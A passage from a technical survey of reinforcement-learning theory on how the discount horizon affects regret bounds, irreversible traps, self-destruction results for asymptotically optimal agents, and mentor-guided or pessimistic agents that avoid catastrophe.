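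Boone and Zhang (2024) later gave the first computationally efficient algorithm to reach the optimal rate, but it is guaranteed to do so only after C^10 · S^40 · A^20 steps, or about 10^66 in the same example. FOCUS needs C²S³A steps, or 20 million. If the designer knows the span, this falls to CS³A steps, or 200,000. Zamir and colleagues prove that without knowledge of the span, no algorithm can reduce the part of the regret that dominates early on below order C²SA. FOCUS achieves CS²A when the span is known, so some advantage from knowing it is unavoidable.

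FOCUS still requires T in advance. If the run length is unknown, the agent can start with T = 1,000 and restart the algorithm with T doubled each time it reaches the end. Bounds that grow like √T then add up to at most about 3.4 times the bound for the last period. The quasi-horizon grows roughly in proportion to the agent's age, as it does under the quadratic discount, but an agent that changes its discount factor this way may abandon its earlier plans.

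### Regret under general discounts

Mandal and colleagues give regret bounds for polynomial discounts, which weight the reward at step h of an episode by h^(−p) with p above 1. These are the power discounts of the earlier sections, except that the step count restarts with every episode. Their algorithm plans up to an effective horizon, treats the weight beyond it optimistically and computes values backwards from that horizon. The horizon grows with the number of episodes T.

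| Discount | Growth of regret | Growth of planning horizon | Horizon formula at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1.5 | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| p = 2 | T^(2/3) | T^(1/3) | 100 |
| p = 3 | T^(3/5) | T^(1/5) | 16 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | T^(1/2) | ln T | 1,375 |

The regret bound grows faster with T when the weights fall more slowly. The geometric bound grows most slowly with T, but it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)^1.5, which is a thousand times larger for γ = 0.9999 than for γ = 0.99.

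Mandal and colleagues simulated a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, with random episode lengths averaging 20 steps, which corresponds to γ = 0.95. Over 100 episodes, their algorithm had lower regret than versions of a standard algorithm that assumed fixed lengths of 10, 20 or 30 steps. Under polynomial discounts, their algorithm did about as well as the best of these versions.

We can learn little about recovery from these results, because each episode begins in a new starting state and the agent never has to repair an error from an earlier one. The same limitation applies to *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proves that regret need not depend on the episode length at all if the total reward per episode is at most 1. With S states and A actions, its bound over K episodes is about √(SAK) + S^8 · A^3. For 10 states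 and 2 actions, the second term is 800 million, and the first exceeds it only after about 3 × 10^16 episodes.

### Changing the horizon during training

A high discount factor also makes learning slower and less stable. Each pass of value iteration multiplies the error by at most γ, so guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction takes 459 passes with γ = 0.99 and 46,050 with γ = 0.9999. Errors in the updates can also accumulate. If every update is wrong by up to 0.001, the estimate of the unnormalised discounted total can be wrong by 0.1 with γ = 0.99 and by 10 with γ = 0.9999. Wasting a single step loses at most 1 unit of reward, so an error of 10 can easily hide the loss.

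One response is to start with a short horizon and lengthen it during training. In 2015, François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst did this with a deep Q-network, a neural network that learned to play Atari games. They repeatedly raised the discount factor γ, each time multiplying 1 − γ by 0.98, which lengthens the quasi-horizon by about 2 per cent. Going from 20 steps to 100 takes 80 such increases. They reported that the network needed significantly fewer learning steps, and linked the benefit to the instability of neural networks at high discount factors.

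A method that raises its discount factor as it learns can also have a guarantee. Zurek and Chen describe one, a Q-learning method by Jin and colleagues (2024), that does not need to know the span or the diameter. But its sample bound grows with the eighth power of τ/ε, where τ is the time the slowest policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. For τ = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 10^32 samples for each state and action.

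The best horizon in practice depends strongly on the task. Samiei and colleagues tested nine discount factors in small grid worlds, with quasi-horizons doubling from 2 to 512 steps, and also tested no discounting. The best horizon for collecting 40 scattered rewards was 16 steps, rising to 32 when the rewards were spread more widely. Reaching a distant goal while avoiding lava needed a horizon of 32 to 512 steps. In a task that combined a large temporary reward with small ones nearby, the best horizon was 128 steps.

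Their adaptive agent learns a separate value estimate for each of the ten discount factors, and a small network sets the weight of each estimate in each state. The agent trained on the three tasks in turn, for 4,000 episodes each. In all ten runs, its total reward was between 36 and 40 out of 40, comparable to the best single discount factor for each task. But the weights varied from run to run, and in five runs the network gave more weight to poorly performing discount factors in the third task. The experimenters also reset the exploration and learning rates at every change of task. The agent's horizon depends on the task and not on the agent's age, so it can shrink as well as grow, and the method does not guarantee that the loss from late errors will vanish.

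If a task ends at a goal, the designer may not need a discount factor. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which discounting makes an agent fail to reach its goal, and recommends minimising the true cost, such as time or energy, instead. The total cost is finite without discounting if the agent can reach the goal and stop there, but this approach does not help an agent whose task never ends.

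## What does the horizon change when an error cannot be undone?

A growing horizon makes an agent avoid permanent losses that it can foresee, but gives it no information about which untried actions cause such losses. Some guarantees for learning agents require the agent to find out by trying those actions.

### Two environments that an agent cannot tell apart

In the two environments described earlier, the first action, a or b, leads to a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever, and the environments differ only in which action has which effect. A policy that always begins with the same action has linear regret in one of them, and choosing at random does not avoid this. If a policy begins with a with probability q, its regret over m steps is (1 − q)m where a is the better action and qm where b is. These add up to m, so the regret is at least m/2 in one of the environments.

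No discount function can change this, because the agent has no information when it chooses and can't correct its choice afterwards. Leike and colleagues credit Hutter's 2005 book with the point that traps make worst-case regret linear in general classes of environments. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy uses a similar pair of environments to argue that an agent needs prior knowledge or outside help to avoid traps.

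### A trap that the agent can foresee

If the agent knows where the trap is, its horizon matters a great deal. Suppose an agent earns 1/2 per step and receives a single offer of 1 per step for 100 steps, followed by 0 forever. Refusing is worth 1/2. Accepting at step t is worth

1 − Γ_(t+100)/Γ_t,

the share of the remaining weight that falls on the next 100 steps. The agent accepts if this share is more than half.

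| Discount function | Value of accepting at t = 100 | Value of accepting at t = 10,000 | The agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.63 | at every age |
| Square-root | 0.98 | 0.39 | until about step 5,150 |
| Power, β = 3 | 0.75 | 0.02 | until about step 241 |
| Quadratic | 0.50 | 0.01 | until step 99 |
| Near-harmonic | 0.13 | 0.001 | until about step 11 |

The quadratic agent is indifferent at step 100 and refuses at every later step. The values are the same as the losses from a 100-step repair, because both depend on the weight of the next 100 steps. As the horizon grows, those steps make up a smaller share of the remaining weight, so temporary losses and gains matter less to the agent. The permanent loss that follows the gain eventually takes up almost all of that weight.

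A geometric agent that accepts the offer has linear regret even though it knows its environment exactly, as does the geometric agent that never sets out on the 69-step journey. If an agent accepts the offer at step 10,000, its regret by step 1,000,000 is about 494,900.

A higher fixed discount factor helps only against short offers. With γ = 0.999, the agent refuses the 100-step offer at every age but accepts one that lasts 693 steps or more. An agent with a growing horizon eventually refuses an offer of any fixed length, but it may keep accepting offers that lengthen with its age. For example, the quadratic agent at age t accepts an offer that lasts t + 1 steps.

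The horizon also grows too late to protect a young agent. At step 1, the quadratic agent values the 100-step offer at 0.99 and accepts it, and it can't undo that choice once it becomes more patient. A designer who expects such offers could start the agent's clock at 10,000 instead of 1, so that its half-weight horizon starts at 10,000 steps.

### A trap that the agent cannot foresee

Suppose an untried action leads to a reward of 1 forever with probability p and 0 forever otherwise, and the agent can instead safely earn 1/2 per step. Trying the action is worth p at every age and under every discount function, because the reward never changes afterwards. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore tries it only if p is above 1/2.

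For a trial that costs a single step, the threshold tends to zero as the horizon grows. Intermediate cases lie between these two. If a failed trial leaves the agent with no reward for D steps, after which it earns 1/2 again, trying is better than never trying if

p > (1 − g)/(2 − g), where g = Γ_(t+D)/Γ_t.

| Time to recover from a failed trial | Geometric, γ = 0.99, any age | Square-root, t = 10,000 | Square-root, t = 1,000,000 | Quadratic, t = 10,000 | Quadratic, t = 1,000,000 |
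|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 steps | 39% | 28% | 5% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 steps | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 1% |
| never | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The threshold in the last row depends only on what the agent stands to gain and lose. If the agent could safely earn 0.9 per step instead of 1/2, it would try the action only if p were above 90 per cent. A threshold of 50 per cent is not very cautious. At p = 0.6, a Bayes-optimal agent of any age tries the action and has a 40 per cent chance of earning nothing for the rest of its life.

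An example from Cohen and colleagues shows how a small risk of permanent harm can outweigh the effect of a long horizon. One action always pays 1/2. The other pays nothing at first, but may start to pay 1 at some unknown step. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to this never happening. If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, this probability rises to 102/103. With γ = 0.9, another trial is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than the 1/2 from the first action, so the agent never tries again.

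With the quadratic discount, the agent would not give up for good. From step 204 on, one more trial is better than never trying again, and the same is true some time after every later failure. But if each trial also had a 1 per cent chance of reducing the reward to 0 forever, the agent would stop after the failure at step 100 under any discount function. By then, the chance that the second action ever yields a reward is only 1/103, which is less than the risk.

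### Why asymptotic optimality gives no protection

An agent in a trap can still be asymptotically optimal, because all actions in the trap are equally good. In the two-environment example, every policy, including one that always chooses 0, is asymptotically optimal in both environments.

Leike and colleagues point out that an agent must explore every trap to be asymptotically optimal in every environment, because any trap might contain hidden treasure. Some algorithms learn in episodes and measure regret from the position reached at the start of each episode. Kosoy similarly observes that, in sufficiently general classes of environments, these algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter.

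Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about agents that are asymptotically optimal in all environments with computable probabilities. The theorem applies to any event, such as the destruction of the agent. An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to some kind of situation that a program can recognise, and from which a fixed, computable plan of k steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε.

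The theorem also needs the "No Heaven" assumption, which excludes environments where the agent's value comes arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of its effective horizon. Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the agent is weakly optimal, every event either happens or stops being accessible from situations that make up a positive fraction of the agent's life.

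For destruction, this means the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

### Trying everything

The proof first shows that a strongly optimal agent carries out every computable plan infinitely often, provided the situation for starting it keeps recurring. Suppose the agent has carried out a plan n − 1 times and never does so again. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the agent completes the plan for the nth time, and then gives a reward of 1 at every step.

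The agent never completes the plan again, so it can't tell the two environments apart and behaves the same way in both. Whenever it is one step from completing the plan, the optimal value in the second environment is 1, but the agent's own value is below 1 by a fixed amount because of the No Heaven assumption. If the agent passes up this opportunity infinitely often, the gap between the two values doesn't tend to zero, so the agent isn't strongly optimal in the second environment.

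For a one-step plan, this shows directly that the agent must try the plan again. For longer plans, the proof is by induction. If the agent carries out the first k − 1 steps of a k-step plan infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step from completing the plan.

Each attempt at a destructive plan succeeds with probability at least ε, so the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 1 per cent, this bound is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

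Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity. A strongly optimal agent could not leave such an idea untested while it could still jump.

The theorem assumes nothing about the discount function beyond its role in the definitions of value and optimality. A growing horizon can extend the conclusion to agents that are optimal only in mean, such as Thompson sampling agents. Suppose a destructive plan of k steps is available at every step. In the second environment, completing the plan leads to a reward of 1 forever. Under a growing horizon, the plan is therefore worth nearly 1 late in the agent's life, even before the agent starts it. If the agent had a positive probability of never trying the plan again, the expected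 gap between the optimal value and the agent's value would not tend to zero.

Under geometric discounting, the reward at the end of the k-step plan is worth only γ^k when the agent starts. For γ = 0.99 and k = 100 this is 0.37, so an agent that already earns 1/2 per step can ignore the plan and still be optimal in mean.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem gives no time by which destruction must happen, so an agent that explores more and more rarely could survive for longer than any designer cares about.

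The second environment in the proof is also highly artificial. The theorem applies only to agents that can't rule out such environments in advance. If a designer knows enough to exclude them, an agent can be optimal in all remaining environments without testing every plan. The designer could also use that knowledge to specify which actions are catastrophic, but designers often don't have it for complex environments.

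Incapacitation is not always bad. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. An agent whose overseers have removed every means of self-destruction would also satisfy the theorem, and it might still do its job well. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents trying to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that the child may break an arm but not their neck.

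An environment with permanent dangers requires a standard other than asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues propose that the agent should do at least as well as a mentor, which may be a person or an existing policy that the designer trusts.

### Learning from a mentor

Their agent, Mentee, explores only by deferring to the mentor, who then chooses its action. The probability that it defers depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy. At all other steps, it follows the policy with the highest expected value under its current beliefs. The probability of deferring tends to zero, and the value of Mentee's policy eventually matches or exceeds the value of the mentor's policy.

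The guarantee for Mentee requires a bounded effective horizon, as does the one for Inq, whose exploration rule Mentee adapts. It therefore covers geometric discounting but not discount functions whose effective horizon grows without bound.

Mentee explores safely if its mentor does, but it could still destroy itself when it is not exploring if its beliefs are wrong. Its guarantee, like asymptotic optimality, compares values from the position the agent has already reached, so an agent that falls into a trap can still meet the guarantee.

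Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, while deferring to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. All the agents used γ = 0.99 but planned only six steps ahead, which covers about 6 per cent of the discount weight. The experiment is therefore better evidence about safe exploration than about the effect of the horizon.

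Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning has a stronger guarantee because it measures regret against the best policy from the start of the agent's life, so the full loss from falling into an avoidable trap counts as regret. At each step the agent either chooses an action itself or lets an advisor choose and observes the advisor's action. The guarantee requires that the advisor never take an action that reduces the best achievable long-run reward, and that in every state it take an optimal action with at least a small probability ε.

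The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling, with hypotheses about both the environment and the advisor. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action according to every hypothesis that is still plausible. If so, it treats the action as safe; otherwise, it delegates.

Kosoy uses geometric discounting and proves that the normalised regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), which tends to zero as γ tends to 1. The number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the quasi-horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the regret falls to a tenth of its previous value and the typical number of delegations rises tenfold.

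The result assumes finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and the bound can be very loose. Suppose there are 10 hypotheses and 2 actions, the advisor acts optimally at least 10 per cent of the time, and a recoverable error loses about 100 units of reward. If we ignore an unspecified constant factor, the bound falls below 1 only when the quasi-horizon exceeds about 2.8 billion steps. The agent's settings also depend on γ, so the theorem doesn't cover a single agent whose horizon grows over time.

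### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent can eventually ask for help in every state if there are finitely many, but in an infinite state space it has to judge whether advice from one state still applies in another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) first study this problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* for an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent maximises the product of these payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T steps.

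*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to an agent that also has to earn reward. The paper uses no discounting, so each of the T steps counts equally. Regret is the mentor's total expected reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and then follow their own trajectories. If the mentor reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 forever and the agent reaches one that gives 0 forever, the agent's regret grows with every step.

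The main assumption, local generalisation, is that if the mentor takes an action in one state, taking that action in a nearby state has nearly the same consequences as doing what the mentor would do there. The difference is at most L times the distance between the states, for some constant L. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually also apply to an otherwise similar 3.1 mm spot.

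The agent keeps an estimate of the mentor's policy and improves it with occasional random queries. When the estimate proposes an action, the agent takes it if the mentor has taken the same action in a state within T^(−1/(n+1)) of the current one, where n is the dimension of the state space. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. If the estimate was right, the new query is more than this distance from all earlier queries of this kind with the same answer, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit into a bounded region. If the estimate was wrong, the new query may be close to an earlier one with the same answer, but the random queries limit how often the estimate is wrong. The share of steps at which the agent asks therefore tends to zero as T grows.

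Regret can be sublinear only if the agent's total additional risk of catastrophe tends to zero as T grows. A catastrophe can lose the agent up to T units of reward, so even a fixed additional risk of 1 per cent over its whole life could add T/100 to the regret. The algorithm's total additional risk falls roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Multiplying by T gives a regret of about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the number of queries grows at the same rate.

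Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 32,000 for a million steps in one dimension, but about 530,000 in ten, so the agent might have to ask at more than half of its steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are only barely sublinear in high dimensions. The algorithm also needs exact distances between states, which amounts to recognising unfamiliar situations perfectly. They describe that as a major open problem.

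### Pessimism about possible environments

An agent can also evaluate its plans more cautiously. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, construct an agent that keeps the most probable environments, adding them in order until their combined posterior probability exceeds a number β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments.

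In the example of the unknown trap, this raises the threshold for trying the action from 1/2 to β under every discount function. At p = 0.9 and β = 0.95, the agent has to consider the environment in which the action leads to 0 reward forever, so it keeps the safe reward of 1/2. But it would also refuse a harmless trial that used up a single step, because the worst case is still slightly worse than not trying. A growing horizon would make that step matter less, but the agent would still refuse the trial.

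The pessimistic agent therefore relies on a mentor to explore. It samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its posterior. It defers to the mentor if following that model in that environment has a sufficiently higher value than the agent's own worst-case value, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and that the probability of deferring tends to zero.

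Their safety theorem states that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor takes the action that causes it. The designer doesn't have to specify the event. For any event E, the proof considers an environment that matches the true one until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, the agent's observations can't make this environment less likely relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering this environment, so any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero.

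The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the prior probability of the true environment and c is the prior probability of the environment with the trap, divided by w. If c and w are both 0.01, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1 per cent requires β to be at least 0.999999. The bound improves if the agent first learns while the mentor acts for a while, because the posterior probability of the true environment can then be much higher than its prior probability. The agent's set of environments must also be rich enough to include the one with the trap, which generally makes exact computation infeasible.

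*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a simpler agent whose pessimism comes from rescaling its rewards. It maximises expected value at almost all steps, and its mentors intervene less and less often. Unlike in Cohen and Hutter's result, the performance guarantee includes a rate of convergence, and the safety bound does not weaken as the environment becomes more complex.

### Which discounts these guarantees cover

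The mentor-based guarantees assume the following.

| Agent | Environments | Discounting | Standard for its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee, by Cohen and colleagues | all computable | any with a bounded horizon | the mentor, from the agent's present position |
| Delegative agent, by Kosoy | finite MDPs, finitely many hypotheses | geometric, with γ tending to 1 | the best policy, from the start |
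| Help-seeking agent, by Plaut and colleagues | MDPs with local generalisation | none, T equally weighted steps | the mentor, from the start |
| Pessimistic agent, by Cohen and Hutter | any countable class | geometric | the mentor, from the agent's present position |

None of these performance guarantees covers a single agent whose horizon grows without bound. In Cohen and Hutter's proof, any lasting advantage of the mentor would have to come from rewards ever further in the future. Geometric discounting rules this out because rewards more than k steps away have a total weight of γ^k, which tends to zero as k grows. If the horizon grows, the weight beyond any fixed k tends to 1 as the agent ages, so this step of the proof fails.

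Their safety theorem doesn't have this limitation, because its proof uses only the fact that a reward of 0 forever has value 0, which is true under every discount function. A pessimistic agent with a quadratic or square-root discount would therefore have the same protection against causing unprecedented events, but the proof that the agent eventually does as well as its mentor would not cover it.
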